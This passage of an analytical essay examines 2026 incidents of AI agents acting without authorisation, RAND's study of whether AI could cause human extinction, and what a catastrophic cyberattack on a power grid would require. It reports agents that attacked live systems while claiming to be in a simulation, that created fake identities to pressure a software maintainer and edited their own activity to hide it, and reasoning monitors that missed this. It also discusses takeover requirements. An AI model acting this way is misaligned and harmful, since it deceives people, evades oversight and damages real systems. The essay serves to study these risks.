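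Anthropic had meanwhile tested the simulation theory by restarting the models from chosen points in the original runs and editing the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

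The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the edited text contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of what was off limits might have prevented much of the damage. The research model had stopped on its own in the original run but continued its attack in most of the reruns, which suggests that it may have stopped by luck, a possibility that could not have been detected from a single transcript.

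Anthropic also tested several models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the task could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm real systems. It may also understate it if they would mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says that uncertainty about the set-up makes it hard to know how concerning the rate is.

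The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the cases as one problem in the supply of tests rather than four independent model failures, because the same firm had built all the tests. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But in reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking as the configuration error became more obvious, so the error does not fully explain the behavior of at least that model. Anthropic calls this recklessness in pursuit of a task, and found no goals beyond the assigned one and no attempt to evade oversight. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate the cases independently.

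Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real. This is a problem for oversight even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. A separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

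### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in two simulated computer networks. AISI left the internet connection open on purpose, to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

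In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people.

A human maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the files opened one only in a secure environment. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and ended every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented it. The agents did not try to break out of AISI's test environment.

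Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules. But in some runs, an agent behaved this way even though it had the information to solve the task as intended, so an impossible task cannot be the whole cause. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people because it assumed their training made that instruction unnecessary. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, a doubt that also appears in the technical report quoted by Willison. Reruns like Anthropic's, with stronger or weaker evidence that the situation was real, could help settle this.

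The 19 actions were also not independent. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. The count therefore overstates how often a model began acting this way on its own.

### How far the incidents answer the critics

The incidents are good evidence against one of Summerfield and colleagues' objections, that unwanted behaviour appears only in contrived scenarios. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face or deceiving a software maintainer, and the victims were real. A malicious package ran on 15 systems, and its effect on them was the same whether or not an agent was really scheming.

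The incidents answer the objection about role-play less well, because in all three sets the developers or testers had asked a model to act as a hacker, usually in a fictional setting and without the normal safeguards. An agent that goes too far in a hacking exercise may behave differently when managing a calendar or a power station. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reports similar behaviour in ordinary use.

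The incidents also don't provide a general rate. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about 0.004% of its runs. AISI's figure is almost 2,000 times higher, but the two organisations counted different things under different conditions, and Anthropic's search missed a case. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many runs went as intended.

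Of the three inquiries, only Anthropic's used the controlled comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and those comparisons changed the company's conclusions. Anthropic's retraction also supports the researchers' warning about mentalistic language. A model's written reasoning is evidence about why it acted, but Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and kept attacking when that became hard to believe.

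### From unwanted actions to loss of control

The incidents are strong evidence that current agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody requested, that many agents can do so together, and that containment fails even at organisations that specialise in testing dangerous systems. They give some support to Carlsmith's third premise, that it is hard to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. His fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the damage reported from these incidents is far below that. Most of the incidents would probably count as deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale, because people regained control with little difficulty.

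The incidents do not show whether any model has aims that persist. Some of the agents at OpenAI sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with an overriding drive to keep operating. One agent handed its notes to a new agent with a much larger budget, and the shared project continued. A group could pursue an aim this way for longer than any of its members lasted. But the new agent had the same aim because OpenAI had given it the same task. Agents would show a lasting goal only if they continued the project after their assigned tasks had changed.

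No one tested whether the agents could survive a determined attempt to stop them. The agents that coordinated the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's computers and seem to have received no warning before they stopped. When the remaining agents lost access, some treated this as a fault and waited, and one sent the others a message that its login no longer worked. Anthropic reports that no model copied itself out of the company's systems in its first three incidents. An agent that had done so, and could pay for or steal the computing power it needed, would be much harder to stop than any agent in the 2026 incidents.

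## The physical routes to extinction

An AI that nobody could switch off would still need some means of killing everyone, including people who live far from any computer. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines what those means might be. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and he describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

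The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by looking for such a scenario in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. Vermeer doubts that forecasts of extinction, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, are much use to policymakers.

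Looking for a mechanism lets other people check each step against what they know about weapons, diseases and industry. But the hypothesis is easier to defend than it looks, because a scenario can be a serious threat without being a conclusive one. Even if all three searches had found nothing, a fourth method could still exist.

### The last survivors

Suppose a disease infects all N people in the world and kills a fraction f of them. The number of survivors is

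S = N × (1 − f)

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 survivors. Vermeer uses the same example and says that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999999% | about 1 |

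Today's population would have to fall tenfold ten times to reach about one person, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would account for only the first four of those reductions.

The formula also assumes that the disease reaches everyone. If one person in a thousand never caught it, 8.2 million people would survive even if it killed everyone it infected. So beyond a certain point, making a disease deadlier hardly changes the outcome, and the attacker's main problem is reaching everyone.

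That problem gets harder as more people die. The first victims would mostly live in crowded, well-connected places, so the survivors would increasingly be on remote islands or in isolated settlements. They would know what was happening and could turn away ships, avoid strangers or move. Much of the traffic that had spread the disease would have stopped. Vermeer calls communities that isolate themselves the key limitation on extinction by disease.

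Business Today, summarizing a discussion by MIT Technology Review, notes that biological defence favours the attacker, because a defender has to guard against many possible attacks while an attacker needs only one that works. That is a good reason to worry about a pandemic, but the advantage is partly reversed for extinction, because the attacker would have to overcome every refuge with enough people for humanity to recover.

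Recovery depends on where the survivors are as well as how many there are. If each person independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving, about 820,000 people would be left worldwide, but they would be scattered. A city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and most villages would have none. The survivors would have to find one another and learn to feed themselves. An island of 5,000 people that had kept the disease out would still have its families, boats and farms, and might have a better chance of recovering.

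Even the islanders would remain vulnerable for a long time. At a growth rate of 1% a year, 5,000 people would take more than 500 years to become a million. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND team's warning that a greatly reduced population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened today. A few thousand people in one place could die out in a much smaller disaster. But a small population would not necessarily die out, since humans lived in small groups without modern technology for most of their existence.

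### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI could launch all of them, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if they exploded over the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The nuclear winter would therefore be milder than the winter after that impact, though it might still be enough to kill all humans, who depend on harvests.

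An article carried by Scripps News in September 2026 states in passing that people generally understand that nuclear weapons could kill all humans, but it offers no calculation.

According to The Sociable, the RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a role in its decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with political messages or with false technical data, such as signals of an attack. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the systems. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by any of these routes.

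Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, disputes the idea that an AI could simply take over nuclear weapons. She told Scripps News that nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", meaning they are not connected to the public internet, and that engineers build them to much stricter standards than ordinary software. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive, which shows that an air gap can fail when a person carries something across it. Khlaaf's objection is stronger against unauthorised control than against deception, because a false warning could reach a leader who already has the authority to launch.

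Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says that AI amplifies some of the risks of nuclear war but the material risk still lies in the weapons. Vermeer would largely agree, since he recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons whether or not AI is the threat. One objection is that anything that makes an existing weapon more likely to be used is also a risk. An AI that doubled the chance of nuclear war would be extremely dangerous. But RAND's conclusion about extinction depends on how lethal the war would be, and the AI would not make it more lethal.

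### Pathogens

The RAND team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer writes that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. To cause extinction, the AI would still have to find and kill survivors in isolated places by other means. The report's conclusion, quoted by The Sociable, is that the team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

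As the team acknowledges, combining methods would lower the requirements for each. A disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker had another weapon to use against the remaining population centres. But the attacker would also have more systems to control and more chances to fail or be discovered.

Today's AI runs on computers that depend on human technicians, power companies and suppliers. The team expects that these computers would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, stopping the AI before it had killed everyone. The AI would avoid this only if it had already replaced the people who kept it running.

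The team therefore thinks that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects that robots could eventually build factories, energy supplies and more robots, and that people might not notice when they had passed the point of no return. Scripps News replies that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling his Optimus robots, which are nowhere near building one another. According to another RAND publication, on robots and advanced AI, millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although existing security practices should reduce the risk if people apply them properly. An AI without human helpers would need robots that could do work such as repairing a power station, which a robot that can carry boxes or attack a person cannot necessarily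 do.

### Laboratory work and the evidence on uplift

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks that people who fear AI-made diseases underestimate how hard the laboratory work is. He told Scripps News that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, because the order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all matter, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a good design were enough, he says, developing drugs would be very easy. He also says that instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws, police work and controls on supplies have kept the weapons rare.

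Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replies that the AI would not have to do the work itself. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much more intelligent and strategic system might trick a scientist into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggests that an AI could instead use an automated laboratory.

Larsen's reply removes the need for robots at the beginning, but most of Xing's obstacles remain. The person would still need the skill and materials, would have to work through several failed attempts, and would have to stay deceived throughout. Xing's comparison with chemical weapons is only partly reassuring, because a disease that spreads from person to person can turn one failure of control into a worldwide disaster. Controls that stop nearly every attempt might therefore not be good enough. But to cause extinction,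 an AI that started a pandemic would still have to deal with the last survivors.

Experiments can test one part of this dispute, which is how much AI helps people with little training do laboratory work. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, already outperform experts on some written tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. Such tests do not measure manual skill, or whether a beginner would ask the right questions and understand the answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI. The tasks were dual-use, meaning that the same skills can serve medicine or do harm. The team registered its plan in advance and had the results judged independently.

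Only four of about 76 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of about 76 in the other group (6.6%). The trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices finish the sequence, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit because so few people in either group succeeded. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI might have slightly reduced the novices' success or more than doubled it.

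The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on abilities and risks, for its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

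The trial and the system card concern different people, so they do not contradict each other. A well-funded group with trained staff may lack only good advice, which a beginner may not have the manual skill to use. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and its judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a count of completed tasks. Together, the two sources support concern that AI could help an experienced group more than it helps an amateur. Neither measured whether an AI could carry out such a project on its own, let alone reach people in isolated places.

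Defences may improve as well. RAND has studied how people could protect themselves physically from three types of catastrophic pathogen before vaccines or drugs are available. If such measures kept even a small part of the population uninfected, they would disproportionately reduce the risk of extinction.

### Heat-trapping gases

Ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, did not meet RAND's standard for an extinction threat, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

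The team came closest to refuting its hypothesis with the climate scenario. The report calls it "a true extinction threat", because a change in the whole planet's climate would reach everyone, even people remote enough to escape bombs and diseases. However, it also says that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

The comparison with plastic understates the difficulty, because the plastics industry is enormous and doesn't have to hide what it makes. If an AI needed 300 million tonnes in ten years, it would have to arrange production of about 82,000 tonnes a day while concealing the purpose from workers, suppliers, governments and the scientists who monitor the atmosphere. The team concluded that nobody could do this by accident. An AI that already controlled much of the world's industry might manage it, but by then people would already have lost most of their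 means of resisting.

### Four things an AI would need

The RAND team identified four requirements that an AI would have to meet in order to cause extinction:

- an objective to cause it
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and failed to notice what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

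Vermeer says the attempt would fail without all four. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that met them all, perhaps unintentionally.

RAND's first requirement, that the AI have an objective to cause extinction, is the most disputable. It is reasonable for RAND's own three scenarios, in which somebody has to pursue the last survivors or conceal a huge industrial project, but other routes to extinction may not require that intention. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect people to die as a side effect of a superintelligence's use of resources. An AI could also get the objective from a person who wanted everyone dead.

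The last requirement is harder to avoid. An AI might rely on people for years while it prepared, but if it still needed them at the end, it would stop working before it had killed everyone. The exceptions are methods that need no further action once begun, such as releasing enough heat-trapping gas.

Today's systems seem to fall well short of the capabilities needed to cause extinction. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that they could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and gaining access to real-world systems. The agents that AISI tested created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, but the maintainer turned them down. One contributor to the discussion that Business Today summarises sees no realistic way for AI with present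 capabilities to kill everyone, while another notes that some developments people once dismissed as speculative have become more plausible. Both may be right, since the second is describing a trend rather than current systems.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns to reduce such risks, responded to the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. It also argues that RAND overlooked the usual way of taking power, which is to frighten people into submission or make them unable to resist. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The organisation argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method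 and over any period.

If this is right, calculations about survivors are much less reassuring. Remote communities are hard to kill quickly, but an AI that ruled the world would not have to hurry. It could find them one by one, or order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done in many genocides. It could also keep technicians alive to do maintenance until it had built machines to replace them.

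But the Rotterdam comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could enforce the surrender. An AI would also need a means of enforcement, whether robots, human followers or a lasting threat that people believed. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate the news and social media, or steal money and hire people. The tests and incidents of 2026 make small-scale versions of this believable, but governing billions of people against their will would be far harder.

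Most conquerors want living subjects, and an AI that had already won would no longer need to kill people to defend itself. Under this argument, extinction would follow only if the AI wanted people gone or cared so little about them that it destroyed what they needed. The reply therefore shows that RAND's three scenarios are too narrow to establish that extinction is very unlikely, but not that extinction would probably follow a loss of control. The Observatory admits that its account is speculative, and commenters complained that it gave no concrete example.

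It also disputes RAND's policy advice. Vermeer rejects halting AI development because people value AI's likely benefits, and he recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful heat-trapping gases and better monitoring for pandemics. The physical analysis directly supports the last three measures. The case against a halt depends on how much benefit people should give up to avoid an uncertain catastrophe, and studies of warheads or diseases cannot determine that.

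### Means that nobody can list

Soares thinks lists of weapons miss the point. He told Scripps News that he worries about an AI that could start with hardly any resources and build its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, without needing to seize anyone's arsenal. In his view, if AI improved itself until it far exceeded human ability, it would find methods that people cannot imagine, so they could expect to lose without knowing how.

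This would be true even if RAND's hypothesis were correct, because the hypothesis is about scenarios that people can describe, and Soares expects the decisive method to be one they cannot describe.

Chess provides the usual illustration. Someone who plays a much stronger opponent can predict defeat without predicting a single move. The Elo rating system makes the prediction exact. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is

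1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point lead gives an expected share of 91%, and an 800-point lead gives 99%. The formula uses no information about either player's plans, so predicting an outcome without knowing the method is sound in principle.

The formula is reliable because both players have a record of games under the same rules and start with equal pieces. No superhuman AI has a record of contests with humanity, and the rules of such a contest are only partly known, since nobody can say in advance which technologies are possible or how long they take to build. An AI with some stolen computing time and no factories would also start with far fewer resources than humanity. In chess, a player with only a king cannot win, however skilful, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Greater intelligence might make up for the AI's lack of resources, but predicting that it would requires evidence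 about laboratories, machines and people.

A defender can reply that, unlike a chess player, an AI could acquire more pieces during the game, for example by earning money or persuading people to help. RAND's three scenarios may also not be exhaustive, since a military planner in 1900 who listed every way to destroy a city in a day would have left out the atomic bomb. But building the first atomic bombs took huge factories and more than 100,000 workers, so an unforeseen method can still require a great deal of time and industry. There may also be unforeseen obstacles. An essay in Noema argues that extinction is extremely unlikely because physical limits would give people many opportunities to intervene before an AI could go rogue in this way. That conclusion is also stronger than the evidence supports, because nobody knows how well a superhuman system could work around those limits.

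The argument from unforeseen means supports the claim that an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome. That conclusion also requires assuming that the unknown methods would be quick enough, and hard enough to detect, to succeed, and that the AI's aims would lead it to use them.

Khlaaf objects that such claims cannot be tested. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He accepts it in casual conversation or debate, but thinks laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Larsen's forecast, for example, is hard to falsify. He says superintelligence is going to happen unless people take deliberate steps to stop it, so if it never arrived, he could credit almost any regulation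 or delay.

Defenders of the extinction claim still need to test the steps that would lead to extinction, although they can fairly say that nobody can demand an example of the final outcome, since a government that waited for one would have waited too long. Researchers could give an AI a harmless but unfamiliar project in an automated laboratory and measure how often it needed human help. They could also measure how long robots kept a small data centre running without human repairs. Repeated failures would count against any forecast that AI could soon manage without people, and successes would make RAND's most demanding requirement seem closer to being met. A defender who dismissed every failure because a superintelligence would do better would be making the claim that Khlaaf objects to.

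Lin offers a psychological explanation for the disagreement. He says programmers have the profound experience of seeing a lifeless machine do what they wanted, and this tempts them to expect limitless progress. He may be right about some of them, but how someone came to hold a belief does not determine whether it is true. Sceptics could also be biased, for example by a tendency to assume that something which has never happened never will. The laboratory and data centre tests would be useful to both sides because their results would not depend on anyone's motives.

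## What a catastrophic attack on a power grid would require

Blacking out a region is much easier than killing everyone in it, and cyberattacks have already caused blackouts. The best-documented outages lasted hours and affected a small part of one country. A catastrophic attack would have to cut off hundreds of times as many people and keep the power off while engineers worked to restore it.

### How a grid stays in balance

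A grid stores very little energy, so power stations must supply almost exactly what customers use at every moment. The current alternates at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America, and large generators across a region spin in step with this frequency. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls. The frequency rises if supply exceeds demand.

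Engineers can calculate how fast this happens:

rate of change of frequency = f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortfall or surplus of power, and S the combined rating of the connected generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply full output. If a 50-hertz grid with an H of 5 seconds suddenly loses supply equal to 5% of S, its frequency falls by 0.25 hertz a second. European grids begin disconnecting customers automatically at about 49 hertz. If nothing else responded, this grid would reach that level in four seconds, or in two with half the spinning mass.

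No human operator can react that quickly, so the first defences are automatic. Some generators and batteries raise their output within seconds, and slower power stations take over during the following minutes. Operators must arrange these reserves in advance. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes how operators forecast demand minutes to hours ahead to keep the system balanced, and up to days ahead to schedule reserves. They normally plan for the sudden loss of any one large component, such as the biggest power station.

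If the reserves are too small or too slow, the grid sheds load, disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. On 26 November 2026, a short circuit at one Israeli generating unit led to load shedding in several cities. Operators started backup units and reconnected everyone after about 20 minutes, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026).

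Protective relays guard the equipment itself by measuring quantities such as current, voltage and frequency. If these leave the safe range, a relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the line, transformer or generator. This can cause an outage, but engineers can often return a disconnected transformer to service within hours. Replacing a destroyed one can take many months because manufacturers build large transformers to order.

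### How a failure spreads, and where it stops

Suppose three identical lines carry power into a city, and each can carry 500 megawatts. On a mild day the city needs 900 megawatts, so each line carries 300, and if one fails, the other two carry 450 each. In a heatwave the city needs 1,200 megawatts, so each line carries 400, and if one fails, the other two must carry 600 each. That is above their limit, so their relays disconnect them and the city loses power. A blackout that spreads this way from a single fault is called a cascading failure.

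The largest blackout in North American history began on 14 August 2003. Alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working, and the operators did not notice. Three high-voltage lines then sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. The operators did not know this, so they did nothing to reduce the load on the other lines. Shortly after 4 p.m. another important line failed, and within about seven minutes more than 260 power plants in the United States and Canada had shut down. A joint US-Canadian government task force reported this sequence in 2004 and found no evidence that anyone had attacked the grid.

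Rising voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current, and operators must keep it within limits, as they do frequency. When voltage in Spain rose too high that day, relays disconnected generators, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Automatic load shedding, which is designed to stop a fall in frequency, could not stop the collapse because disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further.

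Both cascades stopped at boundaries. In 2003 most of New England separated from the failing region and had enough generation to supply itself. Quebec kept its power because it connects to its neighbours through direct-current equipment, which does not pass on disturbances in frequency. In 2025 the lines between Spain and France disconnected, and the rest of Europe kept its power. The continental United States has three main grids, eastern, western and Texan, connected only by direct-current links. A cascade in the eastern grid would not spread to the others in the usual way, so a nationwide blackout would require at least three successful attacks.

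Restoring a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few stations, often hydroelectric ones, can start without outside power (a black start). They supply a nearby line, which supplies another station, and engineers then reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand matched. If they reconnect too many at once, the restored section can collapse again. Neighbouring grids can help, as those of France and Morocco did in 2025. When Cuba's entire national grid failed on 19 September 2026 (UA.News, *A blackout occurred in Israel due to a short circuit*, 2026), the island had no such help.

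Relays respond in the same way to a storm, a software fault and an attack, so accidental blackouts are good evidence of how far a disturbance can spread. They are weaker evidence of how long a deliberate blackout could last, because an attacker could disable several carefully chosen places at once and interfere with repairs.

### Attacks, accidents and weather

On 23 December 2015, attackers disconnected substations belonging to three regional power companies in Ukraine. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. In December 2016, attackers cut off a single high-voltage substation and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the 2015 attack, which it attributes to a cyberwarfare unit of the Russian military, to show that hackers can damage infrastructure.

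The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid did so little harm because operators could return the grid to manual control, according to an analysis cited in Robert Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a 2017 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. Knake reports that most experts thought American operators would find this harder because their grid is more complex and some newer equipment may have no manual controls. More generally, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that human operators are a barrier no hacker can cross digitally and also help a system recover.

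The later cases were no larger. In 2023 the security company Mandiant reported that Russian hackers had caused another outage in Ukraine in October 2022, at the same time as missile strikes on the country's infrastructure. In December 2025 attackers targeted energy sites in Poland. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, describes these as distributed energy resources, meaning small, scattered sources such as solar and wind farms. A blog post titled *BREAKING NEWS* relays a warning from the American cybersecurity agency CISA that the attackers damaged control equipment but caused no blackout. The British government has confirmed a cyber incident at a small generator in July 2026.

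*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that hackers had not carried out a large-scale breach of the American grid by March 2026. Weather does far more damage. According to Knake, American utilities reported three cyber incidents to the Department of Energy in 2016, none of which affected customers, while 41 weather events cut off power to 5.2 million customers that year.

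Physical attacks also disrupt electricity supplies. On 24 November 2026, attackers brought down two transmission towers in Colombia and disrupted electricity in five departments. The Rio Times' *Colombia Grid Attack Cuts South-West Power* (2026) reports that supply returned three days later, while the damaged circuits were still out of service. Three weeks before the Colombian attack, Russia struck Ukrainian energy facilities more than 20 times in 24 hours and forced emergency outages in several regions, according to the grid operator, cited in UA.News' *Today, the Russians carried out the largest-scale attack on the energy sector* (2026).

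| Event | Who lost power | Longest outage | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | 50 million people | About 4 days in parts of the US | Line failures and faulty alarm software |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | 6 hours | Cyberattack |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city | About 1 hour | Cyberattack |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | More than 50 million people | Less than a day for nearly everyone | Uncontrolled rise in voltage |
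| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody | None | Cyberattack that damaged equipment |
| Colombia, November 2026 | Customers in five departments | 3 days | Physical attack on two towers |

### Recent press claims

Reports of cyberattacks on power grids often claim more than the officials who investigate them do. After the Israeli outage in November 2026, the Times of India reported a cyberattack and raised the possibility in its headline that Iran was responsible. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) repeated the claim the next day, but warned that it was unconfirmed. By then the Israel Electric Corporation had blamed a short circuit. The company was explaining its own failure, so its statement isn't independent evidence. But a fault at one unit would account for a 20-minute outage that ended when other units started.

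The British case is better supported, though less dramatic than the headlines suggested. According to Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, the Telegraph reported the four-day shutdown and blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator", said the wider energy system had never been at risk, and did not formally attribute the attack to anyone. Many other newspapers ran the story, but SecurityWeek notes that they relied largely on the Telegraph's account, so their coverage adds little confirmation.

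Nobody outside the plant seems to have noticed the shutdown. A government source quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". According to The Irish Times (2026), the national cybersecurity centre is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated operators of power stations. The incident shows that an attack can keep a generator offline for days, but it provides no evidence that the same attackers could disturb the balance of a national grid.

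According to an article from Georgia Tech, precise manipulation of industrial control systems, rather than bombing, blacked out Caracas on 3 January 2026 while American forces were seizing President Nicolás Maduro. If so, this was another blackout caused by a cyberattack, like those in Ukraine. But the article cites newspaper reporting, whereas investigators examined the Ukrainian attacks in technical detail. The military raid also makes it harder to establish what cut the power.

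Investigators found no attacker behind other failures. The Spanish government looked for signs of a cyberattack after the 2025 blackout and reported finding none. In November 2026, the United States had a run of failures that included a daylong Microsoft outage, an hours-long halt to flights and trouble at several banks. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence that the failures were connected or malicious. The problem that grounded flights arose during an upgrade of old equipment.

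### GovAI's $100 billion scenario

The research organisation GovAI has analysed what a much larger attack would involve. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts from a cost of $100 billion and estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to reach it. GovAI calls this four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The comparison with Ukraine in 2015 is easy to check:

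100,000,000 people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

The first figure is about 12,400 times the second. The units differ, though, because a customer is one connection, which may serve a whole household. At 2.5 people per customer, the ratio would be about 5,000. But six hours was the longest outage in Ukraine, so using the average length would raise the ratio.

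The cost estimate, about $143 per person per day, is also plausible. Knake puts the cost of the 2003 blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion, or $80 to $200 for each of the 50 million people affected, many of whom had power again within about a day. A week-long blackout might cost more per day as stored food, fuel and water ran out, in which case a somewhat smaller attack would cost $100 billion.

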